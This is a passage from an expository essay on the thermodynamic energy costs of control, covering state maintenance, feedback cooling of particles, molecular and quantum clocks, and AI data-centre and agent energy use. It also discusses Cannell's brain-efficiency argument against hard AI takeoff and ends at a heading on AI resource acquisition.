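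The minimum energy needed to hold a two-state system in its target state depends on the energy difference between the states. Suppose the system is to spend 99% of its time in the target. If the states have equal energies, the controller must supply at least 4.5 kT in the average time the system would take to leave the target by itself. If the target lies 5 kT above the other state, the minimum rises to 9.5 kT. If it lies 4.6 kT below, heat alone keeps the system there 99% of the time, and the minimum is zero.

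For a system with more than two states, the minimum power for a failure rate ε is roughly kT ln(1/ε) divided by the average time the system takes to leave the target. Horowitz and England (2017) extended the bound to several other kinds of control, including control by a separate feedback device, in *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution*. In all of them, the controller reaches the minimum only if its jumps are much faster than the ones it corrects.

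Living cells face this continuing energy demand because they usually cannot change the energies of their molecules. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a cell would use roughly 100 molecules of ATP, its fuel, every second to keep one small protein inside an open cube a micrometre wide using only driven reactions. That is 1 to 100 times the heat that a fast-growing microbe releases per protein, so there is good reason for cells to use a membrane or a droplet whose contents stick together instead.

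### Cooling a particle with light

Cooling a particle means holding its velocity close to zero. In optical feedback cooling, a detector tracks the particle and a laser pushes against its motion. In *Precision and cost of feedback cooling*, Dechant, Hüpfl and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum power needed to cool particles of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms in surroundings at 300 K. Cooling them to 1.5 millikelvin reduces their typical speed in each direction from about 360 to 0.8 micrometres per second.

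If the feedback stopped, the entropy of the motion in each direction would start to rise at a rate of

(γ/m)(T/T_K − 1)

where T_K is the temperature of the particle's motion and γ/m is the rate at which friction with the surroundings would slow it down, here 2.9 per second. This comes to about 580,000 nats per second. Temperature is proportional to the square of the typical speed, so a tenfold narrower range of speeds again needs about a hundred times the rate.

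Using kT per nat, Dechant and colleagues estimate that removing this entropy takes about 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Their lower bound for the whole process, including the laser, is 0.0018 milliwatts, and experiments typically use about 1 milliwatt. They describe the gap between the first two figures as seven orders of magnitude, but the printed numbers differ by about nine, and the paper's formulas also give about nine with the stated parameters.

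Nearly all of that gap comes from producing the force, because light carries very little momentum for its energy. A beam of power P that reflects straight back off a particle pushes it with a force of 2P/c, where c is the speed of light, so a force F requires a power of Fc/2. The particles need a push of about 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, which requires nearly two millionths of a watt of light. Because the particles move so slowly, this push removes only about 10⁻²⁰ watts from the motion in each direction, and almost all of the light's energy leaves with the reflected beam. The factor of c/2 is specific to light and does not apply to an electrode pushing a charged particle.

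The remaining factor of about 500 between the bound and the experiments arises because the beam is usually wider than the particle, so most of the light misses it, and because the force often comes from a small difference between two opposing beams.

Using more power to gather information can reduce the total power needed. When measurements are imprecise, the laser pushes at the wrong moments and has to push harder for the same average effect. Dechant and colleagues modelled a single particle in a trap and compared two ways of setting the controller. The settings that made the particle as cold as possible used 1.2 milliwatts and cooled it to 0.5% of room temperature. The most efficient settings used 0.042 milliwatts and cooled it to 2.6%. When both approaches aimed for the same temperature, the efficient one used less than a tenth of the power and came within a factor of three of the lower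 bound.

Sensor noise limits how cold the particle can get, because feedback that is too strong amplifies the noise and heats the particle instead. In the model, the lowest reachable temperature scaled as the fourth root of the noise, so a tenfold lower temperature required 10,000 times less noise. *Thermodynamic uncertainty relation for feedback cooling* (2025) describes a general trade-off between cooling efficiency and the rate of entropy removal.

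### Letting the landscape do the holding

The minimum from Horowitz and colleagues applies to a controller that cannot change the energies of the states. A controller that can change them may avoid the continuing dissipation by reshaping the energy landscape so that the target distribution becomes the equilibrium. It supplies the difference in free energy once, and holding the system there then takes no further energy.

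A spring can hold the bead in place. At 300 K, a spring with a stiffness of 0.004 newtons per metre keeps it within about a nanometre, and the spring in a ballpoint pen is tens of thousands of times stiffer. Slowly stiffening a softer spring to narrow the bead's range from 10 nm to 1 nm takes 2.3 kT of work, whereas keeping a free bead within 1 nm by feedback takes at least 500,000 kT every second. With the spring in place, the passive entropy rate is zero because the spring narrows the distribution as fast as collisions with water molecules spread it. Glue can also hold the bead without using power, although a spring made of laser light needs it.

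A barrier can hold a system out of equilibrium. The minimum power needed to keep it there is proportional to how often it would escape. That rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height, so each additional 2.3 kT makes escapes ten times rarer. If the barrier around the silica bead had been 32 kT higher, the average time before an escape would have grown from 3,000 seconds to more than seven billion years. Even with the original barrier, the minimum power needed to keep the bead's bit correct 99.9% of the time would be only about 10⁻²³ watts.

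Raising a barrier takes hardly any work either, as Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer found in their control experiment. But a barrier holds the system in its current state even if that state is wrong, so the controller must reach the target before relying on the barrier, and must lower it whenever the target changes. Feedback remains necessary for targets that keep moving, and for objects like the balanced stick when there is nothing to fasten them to.

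For a one-kilogram book on a shelf with a one-centimetre lip, the energy barrier is about 0.1 joules, or 2.4 × 10¹⁹ kT. Thermal motion will never carry the book over the lip, but an earthquake might. If an earthquake knocked the book off every hundred years, and someone lifted it two metres back onto the shelf each time, the average power needed would be about six billionths of a watt.

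## A clock: the cost of hitting a narrow window of time

A clock has to keep moving and reach the right place at the right moment, whereas a book on a shelf stays on target by staying still. The target for each tick is a short interval around the time it is due, and a more precise clock hits a narrower interval. Steering often depends on a clock. For example, the feedback trap that reset a bit had to locate its particle every 10 milliseconds.

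### Clocks made of random steps

One of the simplest clocks is a molecule that steps along a track, as motor proteins do inside cells. Each forward step releases free energy a, and each backward step absorbs the same amount. If forward steps happen at rate r₊ and backward steps at rate r₋, then r₊/r₋ = e^(a/kT). After time t, the molecule has taken (r₊ − r₋)t net steps on average, with a variance of (r₊ + r₋)t. Someone who counts the steps can therefore estimate the time.

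Let ε be the relative uncertainty of the count, meaning its standard deviation divided by its average, and let Σ be the total entropy produced. Each net step produces a/T, so

Σε² = (a/T) × (r₊ + r₋)/(r₊ − r₋) = (a/T) coth(a/2kT) ≥ 2k

Barato and Seifert (2015), in *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Biomolecular Processes*, argued that the same limit holds for a much wider class of systems. The thermodynamic uncertainty relation is

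Σ ≥ 2k/ε²

An uncertainty of 1% requires at least 20,000k of entropy, or 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules of heat at 300 K, and 0.1% requires at least 2 million k. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the entropy because the errors of independent steps partly cancel, so the relative error falls only as the square root of the number of steps. By comparison, confining a particle to a tenth of its range adds 2.3k.

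The limit does not depend on how long the clock runs, but a clock that comes close to the limit is slow. The table gives the requirements for an uncertainty of 1%, with time measured in units of the average wait for a forward step.

| Free energy per step | Net steps | Entropy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kT | 10,000 | 100,000k | 10,000 |
| 1 kT | 21,600 | 21,600k | 34,000 |
| 0.1 kT | 200,000 | 20,020k | 2.1 million |

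At 10 kT per step, the molecule almost never steps backwards but uses far more free energy than it needs. At 0.1 kT, it steps backwards nearly as often as forwards.

The relation also applies to the timing of single ticks. If the interval between ticks varies by 1%, each tick must produce at least 20,000k of entropy, and the clock typically runs for about 10,000 ticks before it is off by one tick. If a clock of this kind ticked once a second and took a year to be off by one tick, it would need to produce at least 63 million k per tick, which is equivalent to dissipating 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules at 300 K.

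The relation holds for a system in a steady state that jumps at random between a finite number of states, at rates that depend only on its present state. Every jump must have a reverse, and the reverse must lower the count. The relation also holds for continuous motion if friction is strong enough to prevent coasting. Barato and Seifert proved it for any such network of states close to equilibrium, and for a single cycle of states at any distance from equilibrium. For more complicated networks, they conjectured it, with numerical evidence from seven examples. Honma and Van Vu (2026), in *Information-thermodynamic bounds on precision in interacting quantum systems*, treat it as established for classical systems and extend it to quantum systems whose parts exchange information, where information flow and quantum effects can both help suppress fluctuations.

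### Clocks that swing

Brunelli, Mehboudi and colleagues point out in *A Quantum Mechanical Pendulum Clock* (2025) that the uncertainty relation does not limit most clocks people use, because those clocks rely on an oscillator. A frictionless pendulum would swing forever and mark time without producing entropy. A real one loses energy to friction, which produces entropy, and a mechanism called an escapement replaces the lost energy with small, well-timed pushes. But nearly all of the pendulum's progress through its cycle comes from its own reversible swing.

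Izumida (2026), in *Universal Thermodynamic Law Governing Stochastic Pendulum Clocks*, calculated the entropy such a clock needs when friction and the pushes are both weak. Over long times,

Σε² ≈ kμ²/2

where μ measures the strength of the friction. If friction would remove about a quarter of the pendulum's energy in each full swing, μ is 0.05 and the product is 1,600 times smaller than the uncertainty relation would allow. An uncertainty of 0.1% then takes about 1,250k instead of at least 2 million k.

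For a given pendulum, ten times the precision still requires a hundred times the entropy. But reducing the friction lowers the entropy needed at every level of precision, and the formula sets no lower limit on it. Izumida's simulations of three kinds of oscillator agreed with the formula when μ was small. The formula fails when friction is strong, or when the swing is not much wider than the pendulum's thermal jitter.

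### A ring with one dissipative link

Meier, Minoguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics*, designed a theoretical clock whose precision grows exponentially with the entropy produced per tick. It is a ring of n quantum systems, or sites, that share a single packet of energy called an excitation. The excitation starts at the first site, passes from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the last, then jumps back to the first. That jump is the tick and the only step that dissipates free energy. A temperature difference makes the forward jump more likely than its reverse by a factor of e^(Σ/k), where Σ is now the entropy produced per tick.

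In the ring, the excitation moves coherently between sites, as a wave extending over several sites at once. This motion is reversible, so it produces no entropy however many sites the wave crosses. If the excitation travelled by random jumps instead, it would wait an unpredictable time at every site. These variations would add up to a spread in travel time proportional to √n, and every link would have to dissipate free energy to keep the excitation moving forward.

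Waves tend to spread out as they travel, which would blur the arrival time, so Meier and colleagues used a computer to find the best strength for each link. The first few links get gradually stronger, which shapes the excitation into a smooth pulse. The middle links are equally strong, and the pulse crosses them at an almost constant speed with little spreading. The last few get stronger again so that the pulse leaves the ring instead of bouncing back, much as an anti-reflection coating lets light through a lens.

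The travel time grows in proportion to n, while the uncertainty in the arrival time grows only as n^(1/3). The number of ticks before the clock is off by one tick, 1/ε², therefore grows as n^(4/3). Simulations of up to 1,000 sites gave an exponent of 1.31.

A tick that never ran backwards would produce infinite entropy, much as a perfectly pure state requires unlimited energy, time or control complexity. But simulations of up to 200 sites indicate that backward jumps do no significant harm if they are suppressed by a factor of n⁴. This suppression requires 4k ln n of entropy. If these trends continue, the entropy again grows logarithmically as the target narrows. Making the interval for each tick ten times narrower would require about 32 times as many sites but only 14k more entropy per tick.

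The uncertainty relation does not apply to the ring, because the relation assumes that every transition is a random jump between definite states, and not all of the ring's transitions are. The ring still obeys the second law, and without a temperature difference at the last link it would tick backwards as often as forwards.

The clock is a mathematical model that nobody had built when Meier and colleagues described it. In a real ring, the excitation could leak out and cause an early tick, so losses would limit how many sites were useful. Co-author Simone Gasparinetti says in a Chalmers University announcement, *Quantum clocks can be more accurate than expected*, that superconducting circuits could test the theory. Rows of up to 100 coupled microwave resonators with low losses already exist, but a working clock would also need a detector for its ticks, which the figure of 4k ln n does not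 include.

### What it takes to read a tick

Wadhia, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock*, measured the entropy produced by a clock and by its detector separately. The clock, held at 0.18 K, consisted of two quantum dots, tiny regions of a semiconductor that can each trap a single charge. It ticked forward when a charge entered the left dot from one electrode, moved to the right dot and exited through another electrode, and backward when a charge crossed in the opposite direction. The experimenters applied up to 1 millivolt to favour forward crossings. At 1 millivolt, each crossing dissipated 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules, producing a little over 60k of entropy.

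A third dot nearby acted as a sensor because its electrical properties depended on where the charge was. The experimenters passed a current through the sensor, and the current switched among three levels depending on whether the double dot was empty, held a charge on the left, or held one on the right. They also read the sensor by sending a radio signal to a circuit containing it and measuring how the reflection changed. They slowed the charges down until the sensor could follow individual jumps, then recorded for 30 minutes at each setting.

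Recording a tick produced between 10⁹k and 10¹¹k of entropy in the sensor, depending on the method. Even the lower figure is more than 15 million times the entropy of the tick. Wadhia and colleagues report that the radio method dissipated about 1,000 times less than the current method, although the two ends of their range differ by only a factor of 100.

The experimenters then reduced the readout power in steps by lowering the voltage across the sensor and tuning the radio signal away from the circuit's resonance. At the lowest sensor voltage, the three current levels merged into noise. Charges were still crossing mostly in the forward direction, but the forward and backward ticks they inferred from the noise cancelled out, so the readout could no longer be used to tell time.

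With enough readout power, the clock kept time even when its clockwork produced no entropy. With no voltage across the double dot, charges cross equally often in both directions, so the net count stays near zero. But the experimenters could use every jump, in either direction, by adding up the average time the system takes to leave each state it visits. This estimate worked without a voltage, and across the experiment it improved the precision by about a factor of ten. The estimate does not violate the uncertainty relation, which covers only counts that go down when a jump is reversed. The sensor produces the entropy when it makes an irreversible record of each jump.

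The free energy needed for a given gain in precision therefore depends on the clock's design. To make the interval ten times narrower, a clock made of random steps must produce a hundred times as much entropy, while the ring must produce only 14k more. In the double-dot experiment, the sensor produced so much entropy that a change of 14k in the clockwork would hardly affect the total. Similarly, in feedback cooling, producing the force takes far more power than removing the entropy.

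### The record and the apparatus

Wadhia and colleagues suggest that amplifying and measuring the ticks is the most important and fundamental thermodynamic cost of timekeeping at the quantum scale. They are right that this step must produce some entropy, because otherwise the double dot could keep time at equilibrium without producing any. But their measurements do not establish that a readable tick requires close to 10⁹k of entropy.

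The Landauer limit for erasing the record is far below the entropy the sensor produced. Each half-hour recording contained about 111,000 readings with three possible results. Storing every reading separately and then resetting the memory produces at least k ln 3 of entropy per reading, or about 122,000k for the entire recording. At the lower end of the measured range, the sensor produced about 8,000 times that much for a single tick. Even if each reading required 14k, Norton's figure for a step with million-to-one odds in favor of success, the entire recording would require only about 1.6 million k.

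The two readout methods also followed the same charges and produced similar records, so the large difference in their dissipation comes from the equipment. A sensor that responded more strongly to a single charge, or added less noise, could presumably do better than both. How much better is unknown, because the experiment did not test how close either method came to a physical limit.

The measured figures also leave out most of the apparatus. Wadhia and colleagues excluded the amplifiers and the refrigerator for both methods, and for the current method they counted only the power associated with deviations from the sensor's average current.

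A clock can seem more precise than physics allows if the calculation leaves out the entropy produced by recording its ticks. *Feedback-Enhanced Quantum Metrology and Clock Precision under Thermodynamic Uncertainty* (2026) models a double-dot clock with a controller that responds to its ticks. The clock obeys the uncertainty relation when the calculation includes the entropy produced in the electrodes, k ln 2 for recording and resetting each binary result, and the entropy produced by the controller's pulses. It seems to violate the relation when only the electrodes are counted. The terms for the record and the pulses are theoretical minimums, not estimates for any particular controller.

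A controller can divide the thermodynamic cost of a clock among everything it steers at the same moment. *Thermodynamic Cost of Random-Time Protocols* (2025) notes that one clock can serve many parallel experiments, so the cost of running it need not grow with the size of the system, though storing measured times in memory has a separate cost. If one tick triggers the same operation on a billion memory cells, a readout that produces 10¹¹k of entropy adds only 100k per cell.

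## A data centre running AI agents: how far real costs lie above the physical minimum

In the double-dot clock, the sensor that recorded the ticks produced millions of times more entropy than the clockwork. AI agents have a similar imbalance. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using software tools. Its final effect may be a few lines of text in a file, but working out which lines to write can take a powerful computer minutes.

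### From megawatts to bits

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation. Colossus 2 came second with 946 megawatts, somewhat more than the average electricity use of San Diego. At the Landauer limit and 300 K, 946 megawatts could erase about 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits per second.

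Colossus 2 performs far fewer operations than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected its capacity as equal to that of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Dividing the power by the total rate gives 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, or about 240 million times the Landauer limit. This is a best case because it assumes every chip runs at peak speed. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, assume 4 picojoules per operation for training an older set of models, which is 1.4 billion times the limit.

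One operation can erase more than one bit. A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and discards both erases at most 32 bits, so the best case is still 7 million times the minimum. A computer can be designed to avoid most erasures by undoing its intermediate steps instead of overwriting them, as in Bennett's example of the two registers.

### The energy in one task

Agents process much more text than chatbots do. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites figures for GitHub Copilot's coding agent, whose median request contains 68,000 tokens (fragments of words) and produces 247. An ordinary chat request contains about 1,000 tokens and produces about 100.

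A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. At 4 picojoules per operation, a model with 8 billion parameters would use about 70 joules for the chat request. The agent's request would use about 4,400 joules if the model processed all the text from scratch, but the system has usually stored its earlier work on about 63,000 of the tokens. Processing the remaining tokens uses about 340 joules, plus the energy needed to relate each one to the long text before it.

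A complete task involves many such requests. *ProgRouter* (2026), which describes a system for dividing work among models of different sizes, sets an average budget of 4,800 joules for a benchmark task. This budget covers only the energy the graphics processor (GPU) uses above its idle level, and the paper treats the rest of the machine's energy use as negligible.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a coding agent running on a machine with two GPUs. The machine drew 1,406 watts on average, or about 84,000 joules per minute. The GPUs accounted for 56% of this and the central processors for 24%, so metering only the GPUs would have missed 44% of the energy.

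Energy per token can also mislead. Storing a model's parameters in 4 bits each generally saves energy per token, but *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that agents using such models sometimes needed so many extra tokens that a completed task took up to 3.5 times as much energy. Adding agents also tends to raise total energy use. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a setup without agents used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the multi-agent setup used the least in none.

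An agent's 247-token reply holds at most 4,200 bits, because each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits to specify. Writing the reply over random memory cells takes at least 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Generating it took about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much energy.

### Where the excess goes

*Brain Efficiency*, an essay by the AI writer Jacob Cannell, estimates that GPUs in 2021 moved a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, at about one volt. Combining this with the figure for Colossus 2 gives a rough breakdown of the 240 million:

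- one electron falling through one volt releases 56 times the Landauer limit
- each switch moves about 300 electrons
- each operation takes the equivalent of about 14,000 switches, including the energy for moving data and for control circuits

Much of this energy goes into charging wires. A chip sends a bit by connecting a wire to a fixed voltage V or to zero. The wire stores charge like a capacitor, and each full cycle of charging and discharging turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. At half a volt, a millimetre of wire loses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit on average, or 3.5 million times the Landauer limit.

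Ordinary transistors need about half a volt to keep thermal motion from pushing current through them when they are off, but a wire could carry a readable signal at less than a millivolt. Because energy loss depends on the square of the voltage, signalling at this lower voltage would cut the loss by a factor of roughly half a million. To do this, chipmakers would need a new kind of switch or billions of tiny voltage converters.

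Moving data over a distance adds to the loss. At Cannell's figure of 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, fetching one 16-bit number from memory three centimetres away takes 48 picojoules, twelve times the energy of the 4-picojoule operation that uses it. Operators therefore run many requests together so that the chip can use each number several times per fetch.

A chip charges its wires in a fraction of a nanosecond. If it instead raised the voltage gradually over a time τ, the energy loss would fall in proportion to 1/τ, like the friction loss in a slow reset.

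Reliability requires a high energy barrier between 0 and 1, but the chip does not have to turn that energy into heat, as the resets in the feedback trap showed. A conventional chip does so because it drains the charge to ground instead of recovering its energy.

Epoch AI's figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling. Cooling usually uses a fraction of the power that the computing equipment does, so it explains almost none of a gap this large.

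### Computers that recover their energy

A reversible computer would move charge gradually, recover most of the energy, and undo intermediate results instead of erasing them. The laboratory experiments reset bits at close to the Landauer limit, but only one bit at a time, and their figures exclude the energy used by the equipment.

Building a whole processor this way is much harder. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing, said that reversibility can add overheads, so designers must find the point where the energy savings outweigh them, which depends on the quality and price of the devices. He estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

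Thermodynamic computing uses thermal noise in its calculations. Many AI methods need random numbers, which conventional chips generate by ordinary arithmetic. There is no physical minimum to the energy needed to take a random bit from the surroundings. The single-bit experiments support the physics behind both approaches, but they don't show that a processor with billions of parts would save energy overall.

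### Cannell's argument about brains and takeoff

Cannell used energy limits to cast doubt on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI matched the brain, and an AI that accelerated its own development might achieve that improvement quickly. If the brain is already near the limit, most of the possible improvement will have happened by the time AI matches it.

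He argues that the brain is close to the physical limit. In his model, a wire is a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must dissipate up to one electronvolt (the energy of one electron falling through one volt) to pass on a bit reliably. This puts the minimum for the brain's wiring at about 1 watt. He treats each synapse, a junction between nerve cells, as an analog multiplier with 8-bit precision, which needs about 100,000 charge carriers. That adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. He estimates that the brain uses around 10 watts, which puts it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit. He places GPUs within a factor of 10 to 100.

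Chips can be that close to Cannell's limit and still hundreds of millions of times above Landauer's because Cannell's limit is based on most of the present design. It assumes only one electron per switch, but still includes the electronvolt per electron and the thousands of switches per operation.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects to each step of the estimate. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a device can recover the barrier's energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analog. Cannell's method gives about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit analog multiplication, whereas discarding both inputs of a digital multiplication takes less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum, since a hard drive coasting through space moves its bits without dissipating energy. The reset experiments support the first objection, at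 least for slow operations.

Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. A limit on these computers does not rule out better designs.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a test of the wire model that came out of a prize contest. One of the winners calculated the losses in a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 5-gigahertz signal. With an input of 1 watt, the cable would lose 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times less than the lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ in Cannell's model. The cable is too thick to replace the wires on a chip, but the calculation shows that the model's bound is not a law of physics. The contest's organiser had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view and became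 much more sceptical of it.

Physicists interviewed in 2020 by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely, and David Wolpert expected a neuron sending one bit along its fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit. If the brain uses 20 watts, a common estimate, the Landauer limit would allow each of its roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses to erase about 35 million bits per second. By Cannell's own estimate, a synapse performs one operation every two seconds.

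Other critics accepted Cannell's figures for the sake of argument and asked why energy should matter so much. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* argued that electricity would still be affordable for an AI that matched a human but drew 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $2 per hour. In the comments on Cannell's essay, another critic compared brains to birds, which fly farther than planes on the same energy but are much slower. Cannell agreed that human labour costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy it uses. He said he was arguing against a scenario in which an AI improves enormously by rewriting its own code, without new hardware.

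Efficiency limits don't settle whether that scenario will happen, because better software can get more from the same operations. Cannell expects little room for improvement in software too, but concedes that this part of his case is less quantitative. Adding hardware is another route, and he argued that even a tenfold expansion would take time. Epoch AI's figures support this. The leading site had the capacity of 100,000 H100s in mid-2024, and Colossus 2's projected capacity for 2026 is 14 times that. Epoch AI finds that the leading site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth is very fast but requires construction, and the brain's efficiency does not limit it.

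### When a narrower target doubles the bill

A chip uses the same energy per multiplication whether the agent's target is wide or narrow. A narrower target raises the agent's energy use mainly because the right action is harder to find.

The extreme case is blind trial and error. Someone who makes N random attempts and keeps the best typically gets a result in the top 1/N of what single attempts produce. By Yudkowsky's measure, with a single attempt as the baseline, this is about log₂ N bits of optimization. Each further bit requires twice as many attempts and therefore twice the energy. The table assumes 4,800 joules per attempt, the budget in *ProgRouter*.

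| Bits of selection | Attempts | Energy of the search | Time at 946 MW | Landauer limit for the same bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁶ J | 5 milliseconds | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| 20 | 1 million | 5 × 10⁹ J | 5 seconds | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 5 × 10¹² J | 1.5 hours | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10¹⁵ J | 65 days | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 5 × 10¹⁸ J | 180 years | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |

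The last column grows by the same small amount with each bit, as follows from the logarithmic rule, while the search energy grows exponentially. The agent uses the search energy to find an action, and needs to do so only once if it can store the answer and reuse it.

The exponential growth comes from the number of attempts, not from thermodynamics. An ideal reversible computer could undo each failed attempt and recover the energy, but it would still need time to make every attempt.

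Making more attempts helps only if the agent can recognize a success. Suppose one attempt in a million is right, and a test accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. Among a billion attempts, the test accepts about 1,000 right answers and a million wrong ones. An accepted answer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, however long the search goes on. The test supplies about 10 of the 20 bits of selection needed to identify a right answer, and getting the other 10 requires a better test.

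A good search method can avoid most of the computation. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one combination works. An agent that can test only complete combinations needs about a million random attempts on average. If it can test each choice separately, it needs about 30 tests on average, because it gets about half the choices right the first time and corrects the others on the second try. With separate tests, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of bits, where each choice is one bit.

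Knowledge has a similar effect, as with the password that unlocks a channel. If training raises the chance of success on each attempt from one in a million to one in ten, the average number of attempts needed falls from a million to ten. Training also takes energy, but the same training can serve many tasks. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training a small model with 410 million parameters took 2.9 × 10⁹ joules, which is less than the energy used by the million attempts in the table.

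Further training gives diminishing returns. The part of a model's prediction error above a floor is typically proportional to C^(−α), where C is the training compute. Halving that part takes about 1,000 times the compute if α is 0.1, and about a million times if α is 0.05. A narrower target can therefore take a lot of compute even for an agent that learns rather than guesses, but the compute follows a power law instead of doubling with every bit, as it does in blind search.

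Current agents get feedback while they work, so failed steps often lengthen a run without forcing the agent to start again. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that later turns tended to take longer and use more energy, although the machine's power hardly changed. The energy increase of up to 3.5 times in agents with 4-bit parameters also came from extra tokens. The length of a run therefore strongly affects its energy use, but these measurements do not establish how much more energy each additional bit of selection takes.

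### Measuring intelligence in bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures that would connect an AI system's abilities to its energy use. One covers learning and the other control.

*Epiplexity* is the information an agent's internal state holds about the structure of its environment. If Z describes that structure, and W and W′ are the agent's state before and after learning, the newly acquired amount is

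ΔI = I(W′; Z | W)

This is the mutual information between the new state and the environment Z, beyond what the old state contained. Dividing it by the energy used gives epiplexity per joule. An agent that memorizes noise gains nothing by this measure, because noise contains no information about Z.

Takahashi and Hayashi prove that the ratio of ΔI to dissipated heat cannot exceed 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K, if the learner's entropy is the same at the start and end of each cycle. The proof combines two known results. A learner at a fixed temperature must produce at least k ln 2 of entropy for each bit it acquires about its data, and it cannot learn more about the environment than it learns about the data.

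They also show that the ratio has no upper limit if the calculation leaves out the cost of preparing blank memory, the same omission that makes Szilard's engine look like a free source of work.

*Empowerment* measures an agent's control as the largest mutual information its actions can have with what it later observes. An agent that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment, and one whose actions change nothing has zero. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest the same 1/(kT ln 2) as a natural benchmark for empowerment per joule but do not prove that it is a limit.

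Empowerment counts the outcomes available to an agent, so it does not depend on which outcome the agent wants. An agent with a million options has about 20 bits of empowerment whether its goal is exacting or it has no goal. The measure therefore cannot show how energy use rises as a target narrows.

The one worked example compares two language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The smaller model's prediction loss is 3.44 bits per token and the larger model's is 2.98, a saving of 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

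The factor of 3.5 × 10²¹ depends on the arbitrary choice of a billion tokens, so it does not show how far the larger model's efficiency lies below the physical limit. A trillion tokens would have given 100 bits per joule for the same two models. The reduction in the text's description length is also a different quantity from the information about Z in the theorem, as Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge. They report no measurements of epiplexity in its strict sense or of empowerment per joule, and name concrete benchmarks as the next step.

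### What an agent can earn from its surroundings

An agent can also get energy from its environment, as Szilard's engine does. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) worked out how much energy an ideal agent could extract if its actions affected what it observed next.

In their model, the agent and the environment take turns changing the state of a physical register, such as a particle in a double well. The environment leaves an observation S in the register, and the agent replaces it with an action A. If the agent can predict S, it can extract work by letting the register become random. On average, the work per round is at most

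kT ln 2 × [H(A|M) − H(S|M)]

where H is entropy in bits and M is the agent's memory. The agent gains most when its memory predicts the observations but contains nothing about its own actions. Fiderer and colleagues call the highest rate that any agent can achieve the environment's *work capacity*.

Suppose the environment produces 0s and 1s regardless of what the agent does. A 1 is always followed by a 0, while a 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. A third of the symbols follow a 1, so the agent can predict them perfectly and extract kT ln 2 from each. The work capacity is therefore one third of kT ln 2 per round. Fiderer and colleagues prove that in all environments of this kind, the most efficient agents are those that predict as well as their memory allows and act completely at random.

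This is not always true when actions affect observations. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to either observation with equal probability. To predict what comes next, an agent must remember its action. Its memory then fully determines its action, so the first entropy in the formula is zero and the agent cannot gain any work. The most energy-efficient agent remembers nothing and chooses action 0 about 71% of the time, which yields up to 0.27 kT ln 2 of work per round. So in some environments the most energy-efficient agent has to forget some of what it did, even though this makes it worse at predicting.

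At 300 K, 0.27 kT ln 2 is about 8 × 10⁻²² joules. At that energy per round, it would take nearly 2 × 10²⁴ rounds every second to equal the power use of the machine in *Where Does the Energy Go?*

These are limits for ideal devices that waste no energy, and Fiderer and colleagues did not test a physical agent. When the environment has a memory, they leave open whether an agent can always gain as much work as the minimum the environment must supply. Their agents' only goals are to extract work or predict observations. They suggest one could add another goal by making rewards arrive as predictable observations, so that an agent seeking work would also seek the reward.

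## Whether steering costs give an AI system a reason to acquire resources

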